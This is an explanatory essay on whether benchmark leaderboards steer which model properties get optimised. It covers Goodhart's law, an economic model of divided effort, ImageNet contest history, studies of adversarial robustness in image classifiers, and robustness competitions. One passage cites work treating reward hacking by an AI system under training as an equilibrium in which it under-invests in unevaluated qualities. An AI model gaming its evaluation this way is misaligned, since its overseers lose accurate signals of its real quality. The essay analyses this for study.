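# Do benchmark leaderboards shape which model properties are optimised?

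## How a ranking could affect properties it does not score

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed task with fixed test data and a fixed metric, which researchers use to compare models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their benchmark scores. A competition is a leaderboard with organisers, rules and an end date; the best-known one, the ImageNet contest in image recognition, ran from 2010 to 2017. A leaderboard reduces each model to one or a few numbers, but the people who use the model usually care about more than that. They may want to know how well it resists attempts to fool it, or how often it makes up answers. An unscored property is a quality of this kind that does not count towards the ranking.

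Rankings strongly influence research. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) describe the typical life of a benchmark. Somebody proposes it, often with a leaderboard site that takes community submissions, and if it catches on, successive papers try to beat the best score until the task counts as solved and a harder version replaces it. They argue that every benchmark encodes a view of what matters, and that algorithm development gradually becomes tied to that view. The view also affects which model wins. When they re-ranked about 55 language models on every possible set of four of the eight tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark, six different models came first, depending on the set. Developers also have a commercial incentive to rank highly, since leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption, according to earlier work cited in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*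 (2026).

The complaint that leaderboards make models worse at whatever they leave out combines three claims: that teams work on what the ranking rewards, that they neglect unscored properties, doing less work on them than they would without the ranking, and that those properties get worse. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a property can improve even when nobody works on it.

### Two kinds of robustness

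Much of the argument concerns robustness, and the word has two meanings. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that the model gets it wrong. Robust accuracy is accuracy when an attacker may alter each input within a stated limit. For a classifier f, and n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, the formula is

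RA(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of 𝟙{f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ}

Here δ is the alteration, ε is the most that any single pixel value may change, and 𝟙 equals 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum means an image counts as correct only if the classifier is right under every permitted alteration.

A classifier receives a colour photograph of a school bus, 224 pixels by 224, as a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. Under a limit of 4, the attacker may move each number up or down by at most 4, a change a person would hardly notice. If any combination of such changes makes the classifier label the bus a snowplough, the photograph counts as a failure, even if the classifier labels the original correctly. Leaving the picture unchanged is also permitted, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. There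 are too many combinations to try them all, so researchers run an attack, a program that searches for a harmful one, and report the share of images that are still classified correctly. That share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack lowers it.

Robustness can also mean accuracy under distribution shift, a difference between the test data and the training data that doesn't come from an attacker. For example, a classifier trained on clear photographs might be tested on a bus in fog or a child's drawing of one. Because such images aren't chosen to defeat a particular classifier, researchers measure ordinary accuracy on them, which is an average, whereas robust accuracy is a worst case. Two such test sets are ImageNet-C, which contains blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Dehghani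 and colleagues list both among the later extensions of ImageNet. A model may classify foggy images well and still misclassify images under even a very weak attack, so a claim that leaderboards hurt robustness needs to specify which kind.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People who make the complaint often appeal to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The original wording, quoted by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, is that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Steele (1999) explains in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* that such regularities can be real and still depend heavily on the institutions of the period the data come from. On a leaderboard, the regularity at risk is the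 relationship between a model's score and the ability the score stands for.

Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more weight decisions put on a quantitative indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes the answers to questions on the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating. Campbell's law applies to the test scores, but it gives no way to tell whether her pupils also wrote worse essays that year.

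Goodhart's law has the same gap, which a more exact version of the law makes easier to see. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw on recent mathematical work that compares a proxy M (the score) with a goal G (what the developer wanted) among the models with the very highest M. If the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy M − G, meaning that its very large values are less rare, raising the proxy continues to help. This is the "benign" case. As the discrepancy's tail becomes heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal first fades to zero and then turns negative, at which point further optimisation does harm. Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, but that nobody can tell in advance which case applies.

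So the law does not determine the direction of change even for the goal, G. An accuracy score was also never a proxy for adversarial robustness. Even if robustness is counted as part of G, G can rise while robustness falls, as long as the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss. Maier and colleagues assert that strong optimisation gives up large amounts of whatever the proxy omits in return for tiny gains in the proxy. That claim needs a further premise, that gains in the proxy reduce the omitted feature. Sometimes they do, and the dispute about leaderboards is over whether they do in a particular case.

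### A model of divided effort

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom built a model in which that premise can be varied. One of their motivating cases was a controversy over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow basic skills on the exam. In the model, an agent spreads effort over several tasks, an employer pays for measured results, and the agent bears a private cost that depends on all the efforts jointly. Much then depends on how the tasks interact in that cost. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines two tasks as substitutes when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and as complements when it lowers that cost. Tasks can also be independent.

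The economists asked what wage an employer should offer, and found that when the tasks are substitutes and one is hard to measure, the employer should weaken the bonus on the other, in some cases paying only a fixed wage. The question for leaderboards is narrower, because it concerns only how the agent responds to a given reward. Although a ranking is not a wage, *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) treats any evaluation rule as a kind of contract, to which people respond by putting effort where it improves their evaluation. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) apply a similar idea to language models in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*. In their model, giving a capability more weight makes improving it worth more to developers.

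A stripped-down version, with quadratic costs and no risk, is enough here. A team chooses an amount of accuracy work a and an amount of robustness work r to maximise

w·a + v·r − (a²/2 + r²/2 + k·a·r)

The leaderboard raises w, the reward for each unit of accuracy work. The reward for each unit of robustness work, v, comes from other sources, such as customers who ask for it or scientific interest. (Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that teachers will teach some higher-order skills without a bonus for doing so.) The bracketed term is the cost of the work. Each additional unit of either kind costs more than the last, and k, a number between −1 and 1, links the costs of the two kinds.

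At the best choice, one more unit of either kind of work costs just as much as it brings in, which gives two equations: w = a + k·r and v = r + k·a. Putting a = w − k·r into the second and solving gives

r = (v − k·w)/(1 − k²)

and, by symmetry, a = (w − k·v)/(1 − k²). Now hold v at 1 and let the leaderboard raise w from 1 to 1.8.

| k | Accuracy work a, as w goes from 1 to 1.8 | Robustness work r, as w goes from 1 to 1.8 |
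|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 → 1.73 | 0.67 → 0.13 |
| 0 | 1 → 1.8 | 1 → 1 |
| −0.5 | 2 → 3.07 | 2 → 2.53 |

(The rows start from different levels because k changes the cost of everything, so only the movement within a row means anything.)

With k = 0.5, the two kinds of work compete for the same engineers and processors, so a month on accuracy makes the next hour on robustness harder to spare. Robustness work falls almost to zero, and reaches it at w = 2, even though the team values robustness as much as before (v is unchanged). With k = 0, the two are independent, as they might be if separate groups with separate budgets did them, and the leaderboard has no effect on robustness work. With k = −0.5, they help each other. Cleaning up mislabelled training images or speeding up the training code could serve both purposes, so a stronger reward for accuracy also increases robustness work. The leaderboard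 increases accuracy work in all three cases, but it reduces robustness work only when the two compete.

Wang and Huang (2026) make a stronger claim in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They apply the economists' framework to an AI system under training and conclude that under-investment in qualities outside the evaluation is inevitable. Their proof assumes that the agent has a fixed amount of effort and that each quality depends only on the effort devoted to it, so more effort on one quality always leaves less for the others. These assumptions rule out k = −0.5. They also define "under-investment" relative to an ideal allocation, so their result does not establish whether a quality declines over time.

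The loss to unscored qualities depends on the assumption of a fixed budget. If two qualities are equally valuable, returns to each grow with the square root of effort, and the evaluation scores only one and halves the effective weight of the other, then in Wang and Huang's set-up the unscored quality gets 20% of the budget instead of the ideal 50%. But a famous leaderboard may also attract money. If the budget grows to two and a half times its original size, 20% of the new budget equals 50% of the old one, so the unscored quality loses nothing in absolute terms. The theorem holds the budget constant, but whether prestige brings in that much money will differ from field to field.

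Effort can also go into work that improves neither property. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) studies contests on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, and uses a language model to estimate from contestants' code what kind of work they did. It distinguishes creative work, which contest organisers value, from mechanical work that inflates the observed score and that AI tools have made easy. If much of the extra effort is mechanical, a higher w raises the score without improving the model much, and robustness work may still suffer if the same people would have done it.

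### Work done and properties obtained

Everything listed in the table is a kind of work, whereas robustness is a property of the finished model. It can change as a technical side effect of raising the score, even if nobody cuts any work on robustness. Maier and colleagues mention a vision model that learned to recognise insects from natural photographs and had come to associate leafy backgrounds with insects. That habit helps the score on a test set full of leaves, but the model may fail when the insect is on an unusual background.

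The model can include this side effect by defining the robustness obtained as R = r + s·a, where s is the direct effect of each unit of accuracy work on robustness. If k = 0, robustness work stays at 1 throughout, but with s = −0.5, R still falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as the leaderboard raises w from 1 to 1.8. If k = 0.5, the same rise in w leads the team to cut robustness work from 0.67 to 0.13, but with s = 0.6, R rises slightly, from 1.07 to 1.17, so a cut in robustness work does not by itself show that the models became less robust.

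### What could show causation

The values of k and s in real research have to be estimated from evidence, most commonly by plotting many models by score and by some unscored property, such as robustness, and looking for a correlation. These plots are not much help because the models usually all face the same leaderboard, so w does not vary and the plot cannot show how robustness would differ under a different w.

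Differences in resources can even give the plot the wrong slope. If two teams both have k = 0.5 and w = 1.8, but one can do the same work at a third of the cost, the poorer team does 1.73 units of accuracy work and 0.13 of robustness work, and the richer one does 5.2 and 0.4. At w = 1 they would have done 0.67 and 2 units of robustness work, so the leaderboard has cut it by four fifths in both. But the team that does more accuracy work also does more robustness work, so the slope is positive, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the leaderboard does no harm. A negative slope would not be conclusive either, since a new type of model might be more accurate and more fragile for reasons unrelated to any ranking. Raman and colleagues found that on LM Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two chatbots, developers improve more in the categories where they lag. They caution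 that this does not establish that evaluation causes the pattern, because competition and model development evolve together.

A before-and-after comparison is a better test because w changes. Researchers would measure the unscored property in models from before a leaderboard opened, while it ran, and after it closed. Other things, such as data and hardware, change over the same years, so the comparison also needs a similar task that had no leaderboard in that period. If k > 0, robustness work should recover once a competition ends and the prize is gone. This is a clean test only if the benchmark also loses its prestige, and researchers may keep reporting scores on it for years.

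Organisers sometimes add a property to a ranking, and the resulting change in work on the property already scored is a clue to whether the two were competing for effort. In the model, adding robustness to the ranking amounts to raising v. Suppose v rises from 1 to 1.8 while w stays at 1.8. With k = 0.5, robustness work rises from 0.13 to 1.2 and accuracy work falls from 1.73 to 1.2. With k = 0, accuracy work does not change, and with k = −0.5 it rises from 3.07 to 3.6. However, organisers are likely to add a property when interest in it is already growing, in which case some of the new work would have come anyway.

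Two kinds of controlled experiment avoid that worry. In the first, an experimenter can train the same model with and without a change that raises accuracy, and measure the robustness of both versions. This isolates s, the side effect, and involves no leaderboard. To measure how a ranking affects people's choices, the experimenter would have to randomly assign teams to contests that differ only in what they score, then test every entry on the properties that only some of the contests scored.

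## 2010 to 2017: the ImageNet accuracy competition

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs arranged by English noun. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories. A yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), used a fixed part of the collection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers ran the contest.

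Entrants received about 1.2 million training photographs, each with one label from a list of 1,000 categories, and a validation set of 50,000 labelled photographs for checking their progress. They also received 100,000 test photographs (150,000 in 2010) without labels. Each team ran its classifier on the test photographs and sent the answers to a server. The scores came out when the competition period ended, in time for a workshop where the most successful teams explained their methods. The organisers published the 2010 test labels afterwards but kept all later ones secret so that no team could train on them.

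The ranking used top-5 error. A classifier could give five labels for each photograph, and the organisers counted it as correct if any of the five matched. For N photographs with correct labels Cᵢ and guesses cᵢ₁ to cᵢ₅, the formula is

error = (1/N) · Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

where d is 0 if the guess matches and 1 if it doesn't. Five guesses make sense because a photograph of a dog on a sofa carries only one label, and a classifier that answers "dog" should not lose a point because the label happens to be "sofa". At first the organisers also calculated top-1 error, which counts only the classifier's most confident guess, and a hierarchical error, in which mistaking one breed of dog for another costs less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three put the entries in the same order, so from 2012 they kept only top-5 error. A team's rank therefore hardly depended on how the organisers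 chose to measure accuracy. It did not depend at all on how fast the classifier ran, how much memory it needed or how it coped with altered images.

The winning error fell every year from 2010 to 2014. The table's figures for those years come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the later ones come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which gives no figure for 2016.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
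|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

A trained person makes about 5% errors on the same task. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, when there was little error left to remove. (Whether the gains carried over to newly collected photographs is a separate matter, which researchers tested later.)

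AlexNet's error is reported as both 16.4% and 15.3% because its team, SuperVision, entered two versions. The version trained only on the competition's photographs scored 16.4%, and the version also trained on extra ImageNet photographs from the autumn 2011 release scored 15.3%. The table uses 16.4% because the other winners from 2010 to 2014 also used only the photographs provided. Studies of robustness often give a third figure, about 20%. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, got this figure by testing a single network on only the central part of each validation photograph, whereas competitors could combine several views of a photograph, or several networks, as Clarifai did in 2013.

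### The techniques that lowered the error

In 2010 and 2011 the leading entries were pipelines that people had largely designed by hand. One program described the edges and textures in small patches of an image, another compressed these descriptions, and a fairly simple classifier used them to label the image. In 2012 AlexNet replaced this pipeline with a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image and learns the filters from the pixel values. It had 60 million adjustable parameters. That year's runner-up still used the older approach, and its error rate was 26.2%, almost ten points higher than AlexNet's. The vast majority of entries were convolutional networks in 2013, and nearly all were in 2014.

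*Academic competitions* (2023) lists the ideas that became established through these entries. They include training on graphics processors, which made networks of this size practical, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. GoogLeNet introduced the inception module, which applies filters of several sizes in parallel and allowed a deeper and wider network with little extra computation. ResNet added residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer so that the layer only has to learn a correction to it. These connections let researchers train networks of 152 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight. All of these ideas spread because they helped lower the classification error. *Academic competitions* describes the contest as their catalyst and test bed rather than their cause.

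### Whether the competition directed effort

Participation grew quickly, from 21 teams in the contest's first three years combined to 24 in 2013 alone and 36, with 123 entries, in 2014. However, AlexNet's success may explain this growth better than the contest itself does. A method that much better than its competitors would have attracted researchers anyway, although the contest is where they saw it win.

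A change in what the organisers scored is stronger evidence. In 2013 they added object detection, in which a program has to find every object of 200 kinds in a picture and draw a box around each. Of that year's 24 teams, eight entered the new task and six of those entered nothing else. In 2014 the winning detection score, on a scale where higher is better, rose from 22.6 to 43.9. Part of the rise came from additional training data. But when both were trained on the 2014 detection data, the Amsterdam team's 2013 method scored 26.3 and its new method scored 32.0, so a year of work on the method added nearly six points. Some of the effort may have moved to ImageNet from an older contest, PASCAL VOC, which had scored detection on 20 kinds of object for years, but even so, researchers were following a scored task.

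For the field as a whole, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how far researchers concentrate on the same datasets. They took 26,691 papers on 133 tasks from Papers With Code, a community-run catalogue of machine-learning papers and results, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each task. Economists use this number to measure income inequality. If xᵢ is the number of times papers on a task use dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average use, then

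G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²·x̄)

and a small-sample correction multiplies G by n/(n − 1). The result is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task stood at 0.60. A task with four datasets and 40 uses would have that value if 28 of the uses went to one dataset and four to each of the others. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimate that concentration rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, although more slowly, if at all, in language processing. In the example, a rise of 0.1 would mean that the favourite dataset had gone from 25 of the 40 uses to 28.

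That is a real but fairly modest shift, and it doesn't show what researchers did with the datasets. A paper on adversarial examples with experiments on ImageNet can count as a use of ImageNet, just like a paper that tries to beat the best accuracy. The field could therefore concentrate on fewer datasets while studying more properties of the models. The catalogue also has few papers from before 2015, so the figures cover only the last three years of the competition. They include no comparison with tasks that had no leaderboard.

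In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined what researchers say they value. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and marked every sentence that presented a quality as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Neither justice nor respect for persons appeared in any of them.

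Performance placed high, as we would expect if rankings directed effort. But influential papers evidently also promoted at least one property that ImageNet, the field's best-known competition, did not reward. Efficiency, which here includes speed, memory, energy and the amount of data needed, appeared in 84% of the papers. The sample is limited as evidence about ImageNet because it contains no paper from the competition's own years and comes from general machine-learning conferences, where authors write partly to please reviewers. Birhane and colleagues also leave open whether their data can support comparisons between the chosen years, so the figures are not a reliable before-and-after test.

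Together, the growth in entries, the response to the detection task and the rise in concentration are good evidence that the competition directed researchers' effort, but none of them shows that researchers neglected robustness.

### Research on adversarial examples during the competition

In 2013, the competition's fourth year, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* that they had discovered adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network. According to Rozsa and colleagues, Szegedy's group found them with an optimisation procedure that had access to the network's internals. The procedure was slow, but the altered images often fooled other networks too, including some trained on different data.

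Four of the paper's seven authors also entered the competition. Ilya Sutskever was on the AlexNet team in 2012, Rob Fergus was on two teams in 2013, and Szegedy and Dumitru Erhan were on the team that won in 2014 with GoogLeNet. So people competing on accuracy helped discover the best-known weakness of the winning networks. The contest may have left them less time for this work, but it didn't keep them from doing it.

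Other researchers followed. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) used Google Scholar to count papers on adversarial examples and found 11 in 2014, 64 in 2015, 167 in 2016 and 612 in 2017. This is a 55-fold increase, while papers on deep neural networks increased nine-fold, so adversarial examples' share of the field grew roughly six-fold. The count comes from a proposal for a new robustness competition, whose organisers had a reason to show that interest was high, and it includes papers on attacking networks as well as protecting them. A contest that scored robustness already existed in 2017 and may account for some of that year's papers, but it can't account for the rise from 11 in 2014 to 167 in 2016.

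The strong version of the neglect claim, that researchers ignore whatever a famous ranking leaves out, is false for ImageNet. A weaker version could still be true, because a count of papers can't rule out that there might have been even more work on robustness without the ranking. In the model of divided effort, robustness work can grow even when it competes with accuracy work, as long as the reward from other sources, v, grows fast enough. The discovery of a striking flaw is the sort of event that raises v.

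Research on robustness, which the ImageNet competition did not score, grew very fast over these years but did not quickly produce robust classifiers. Brendel and colleagues write that, despite the many publications, they knew of no significant progress towards more robust networks on complex visual tasks such as object recognition.

### Eighteen ImageNet networks under attack

The claim that robustness got worse rests largely on *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). The study tested 18 networks published between 2012 and 2017, from AlexNet, which labels 56.9% of validation photographs correctly with its first guess, to NASNet, which labels 82.7% correctly. The other 16 were two VGG networks, five Inception networks (including GoogLeNet, the first of that line), three ResNets, three DenseNets and three MobileNets. Su, Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 photographs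 at random from the ImageNet validation set and, for each network, left out those it already misclassified.

Su and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the network, which permits attacks based on gradients. During training, a computer works out how each parameter should change to reduce the network's error. An attacker makes the same calculation for the pixels. To turn a school bus into a snowplough, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the photograph x₀ to

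x = x₀ − ε · sign(∇J(x₀, t))

where t is the label "snowplough" and J is the network's error if t were the right answer. Every pixel value moves by ε in whichever direction makes "snowplough" more likely. A single step like this is a weak attack, and it produced the chosen wrong label less than 3% of the time. Its iterative version, I-FGSM, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each. The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) searches for an image that gets the chosen label while staying as close as possible to the original, in terms of the squared changes over all pixels. EAD-L1 is a variant that also penalises the sum of the absolute changes. Su and colleagues ran attacks towards a random wrong label, towards the label that the network considered least likely, and towards any wrong label at all.

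Their main measure was distortion, the size of the smallest alteration that makes an attack succeed, so a higher value means a more robust network. Unlike robust accuracy, distortion does not require a limit on the alteration to be set in advance. For 100 of the photographs, they also calculated CLEVER, a score that estimates this size without running an attack.

For I-FGSM with random target labels, distortion is the largest change to any one pixel value. Su and colleagues fitted this line to it:

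distortion = [2.9 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2] × 10⁻²

With pixel values from 0 to 1, the distortion needed to fool a model can be estimated as 0.01 × (6.2 + 2.9 ln(error)), where error is 1 − accuracy. AlexNet's error is 0.431, which gives a distortion of about 0.038, and NASNet's is 0.173, which gives about 0.011. On the more familiar scale from 0 to 255, an attacker has to change pixel values by up to about 10 to fool AlexNet and by up to about 3 to fool NASNet. Each halving of the error reduces the distortion by 0.02, which is more than half of AlexNet's total.

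The fitted lines for the other measures slope in the same direction, but some are steeper than others. From AlexNet to NASNet, distortion falls by about 70% under I-FGSM and about 85% under C&W, while the CLEVER score falls by about half. Su and colleagues conclude that designers sacrifice robustness when they pursue accuracy alone, and recommend that designers of ImageNet networks check both.

The trend held when Su and colleagues repeated the attacks on only the 327 photographs that all 18 networks classified correctly. Their main comparison used different photographs for each network, which might have skewed the results. A weak classifier like AlexNet gets only the easier photographs right, and these may also be harder to push into a wrong category.

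### Whether the networks sacrificed robustness for accuracy

The fitted line is weaker evidence than it looks, because Su and colleagues fitted it to only six of the 18 networks: AlexNet, the two VGG networks, the 152-layer ResNet, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. These six lie on a Pareto frontier, which means that no other network in the study beats any of them on both accuracy and distortion. Such a frontier must slope downwards, because if one of the six were both more accurate and more robust than another, the other would not be on it. The best combinations would therefore form a falling line even if accuracy and robustness were unrelated.

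AlexNet, the oldest of the 18 networks in the study, was the most robust, though one of the least accurate. Five years of more accurate designs produced no network that took as much distortion to fool. The definition of the frontier doesn't guarantee that AlexNet would be on it. If accuracy and robustness had risen together, NASNet would have beaten every other network on both and been the only one on the frontier. The finding that AlexNet was the most robust doesn't depend on the line, but it does rely heavily on one old network.

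The line also can't hold for networks much more accurate than the ones it describes. It reaches zero at an accuracy of about 88%, which would mean that an attacker could fool the network without changing the photograph. This is impossible if the network classifies the photograph correctly.

MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network designed for phones, lies off the frontier and was one of the most fragile networks in the study. Its accuracy is 59.1%, so if accuracy determined robustness, fooling it should take a distortion of about 0.036, close to the figure for AlexNet. Low accuracy evidently doesn't make a network robust, and Su and colleagues find that a network's architecture affects its robustness more than its size does.

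Within a family of networks, robustness can increase with accuracy. Going from 50 to 101 to 152 layers raised the accuracy of the ResNets from 75.6% to 77.0% to 77.8%, and Su and colleagues report that greater depth also slightly increased the distortion needed to fool ResNets, Inception networks and DenseNets. Greater depth was among the main ways to do well in the competition. The direct effect of accuracy work on robustness (s in the earlier model) seems to have been slightly positive when designers added layers and negative for at least some of the changes of architecture between AlexNet and NASNet, although the ranking rewarded both kinds of change.

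Two years earlier, Rozsa and colleagues had compared eight networks, from AlexNet to the 152-layer ResNet, and reached the opposite conclusion. They used 10,000 training photographs that all eight classified correctly, and found that the more accurate networks generally needed larger alterations. In their example, a photograph of a tiger shark, a change of 1 in a pixel value (out of 255) was enough to fool a VGG network, while the 152-layer ResNet took a change of 9. Their explanation was that accurate networks separate the categories more clearly. Su and colleagues suggest almost the reverse, that a network which has learned to tell similar dog breeds apart is sensitive to small differences, and an attacker can exploit that. (The 1,000 categories included 120 breeds of dog from 2012 on.)

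The difference in attacks probably explains much of the disagreement. Rozsa and colleagues calculated one direction and moved the image along it until the label changed. If the direction is poor, the image has to move a long way, and the network looks more robust than it is. Su and colleagues used I-FGSM, which corrects its direction at every step and usually finds smaller alterations, so their results are the better guide to how fragile these networks were. The two studies also used different targets and different photographs, with Rozsa and colleagues taking theirs from the competition's training set. The published comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Among the ResNets, both groups found that deeper networks were somewhat more robust.

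The early networks also had little robustness to lose, so the word "sacrificed" overstates the change. Both I-FGSM and C&W succeeded on nearly 100% of the photographs for every network, including AlexNet, and a change of 10 in 255 is still small. AlexNet was fragile and NASNet more so. That difference could matter if an attacker were limited to changes of, say, 4 in 255, but no one could have relied on either network against a capable opponent.

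Even a real decline in robustness from AlexNet to NASNet would not show that the competition caused it. All 18 networks came from researchers who cared about ImageNet accuracy, so the reward for accuracy, w, hardly varies among them. The study also includes none of the hand-designed pipelines from 2010 and 2011, which could show how robust image classifiers were before neural networks took over. Su and colleagues point to theoretical work in which accuracy and robustness conflict even in a very simple setting. If that conflict explains the decline, any effort to raise accuracy might have had the same effect, even without a contest. NASNet was the most accurate network in the study and the most fragile of the six on the frontier, but its fragility is hard to attribute to the competition. Its designers transferred its building blocks to ImageNet after an automated search had found them on a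 smaller dataset that the competition never used.

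## 2017 to 2026: competitions that score adversarial robustness

In 2017 Google Brain organised a contest, as part of the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), that ranked classifiers by how well they withstood attack. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain that they wanted a contest because a researcher who proposes a defence usually also picks the attacks that test it, and may overlook the one that breaks it. In a contest, independent teams build the attacks and want them to succeed.

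### The 2017 contest

Entrants could submit attacks, programs that altered photographs, or defences, classifiers built to resist attack. The organisers collected 5,000 new photographs in ImageNet's categories and kept them secret. They split the photographs into batches of 100 and randomly assigned each batch a limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16, on a scale from 0 to 255, for how much an attack could change any pixel value. They ran every attack on every photograph and every defence on the altered photographs. Attacks had no access to the defences' internal workings and could not test images on them, so they had to rely on transfer, the tendency of an image that fools one network to fool others.

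A defence's score was its average accuracy over all the attacks:

score(d) = (1/(|A|·N)) · Σₐ Σₖ 𝟙{d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ}

Here |A| is the number of attacks, N is the number of photographs, and a(Iₖ) is photograph k after attack a has altered it.

The final round had 107 defences and 156 attacks. TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won the defence track. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the team's method. The team took four existing classifiers and gave each its own cleaning network, which tries to remove the attack's alteration from a photograph before the classifier labels it. The team trained these networks on photographs altered by 14 kinds of attack. The defence averages the four classifiers' answers.

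| Defence | Rank | Average accuracy over all attacks | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| iyswim | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Rafael Moraes | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Organisers' best baseline | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

A real attacker would use whichever attack works best, and the best one against TSAIL left it with 11.8% accuracy. Because the ranking averaged accuracy across attacks, the team had little reason to fix this weakness. Judging by the published scores, 145 attacks counted, so each made up about 0.7% of a defence's score. Raising TSAIL's accuracy against its worst attack from 11.8% to 53.6% would have added only 0.3 points to its average. The organisers calculated worst-case accuracy after the contest, and Moraes would have won on that measure.

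Moraes's defence would probably have scored even lower than 53.6% if attackers had been able to see it or try it out. Kurakin and colleagues note that defences which clean the image first, as TSAIL's did, have failed against attackers who know about them.

The contest attracted work on the property it scored, and the best entries beat the organisers' baselines by a wider margin in each round. But *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that most of the final submissions built on its own network, which the organisers had handed out as a baseline.

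### The 2018 challenge

The Adversarial Vision Challenge of 2018 was harder for defenders. Brendel and colleagues report that an attack could now send a model up to 1,000 trial images per photograph and receive the predicted label for each, though it still had no access to the model's gradients or confidence. A model had to give the same answer to the same image every time, classify each image independently, and answer within 40 milliseconds. The photographs were 64 by 64 pixels and came from 200 of ImageNet's categories.

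The organisers scored a model by the size of the alteration needed to fool it:

score(m) = medianₛ minₐ ‖ŝₐ − s‖₂

For each photograph, the organisers took the smallest alteration that any of the five best attacks had found, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The model's score was the median over all photographs. Taking the minimum corrected the main fault of the 2017 score, because a single strong attack was now enough to lower a model's result. But because the score was a median, a model that the slightest change could fool on 200 of the final round's 500 photographs could still score well.

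The defence track had 352 participants, though this figure may count some teams as one participant. The year before, by Brendel and colleagues' count, it had 187 people in 107 teams. After the contest, the organisers attacked the three winning defences again, this time with full access to the networks. The winners' advantage over the baselines carried over only "to a small extent", so most of the progress was against the restricted attacker specified by the rules.

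### How TRADES trains a network

The winning defence, from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University, used a method called TRADES. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) describe the method in full in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They report that fooling this defence required alterations 11.41% larger than fooling the runner-up.

TRADES is a form of adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against it as training proceeds. Zhang and colleagues start by dividing a network's errors under attack into two parts:

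robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are so close to the decision boundary that a permitted alteration can change the label. Robust error is the sum of the two. One network had a natural error of 13% and a robust error of 55%, so its boundary error was 42%.

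For an image x with correct label y, TRADES tries to minimise

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′))

L measures how far apart two answers are, and x′ is an altered copy of the image. The first term concerns natural error and the second boundary error. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a tiny amount of random noise to a copy of each. Without the noise, the copy and the original would get identical answers, and the gradient would give the search no direction to start in.
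2. Work out how each pixel of the copy should change to push the network's answer further from its answer to the original. Move every pixel a small step that way, and bring back any that have gone past the limit ε. In the experiments below, the program does this ten times.
3. Adjust the network's parameters so that it labels the originals more accurately and gives the altered copies more nearly the same answers as the originals.

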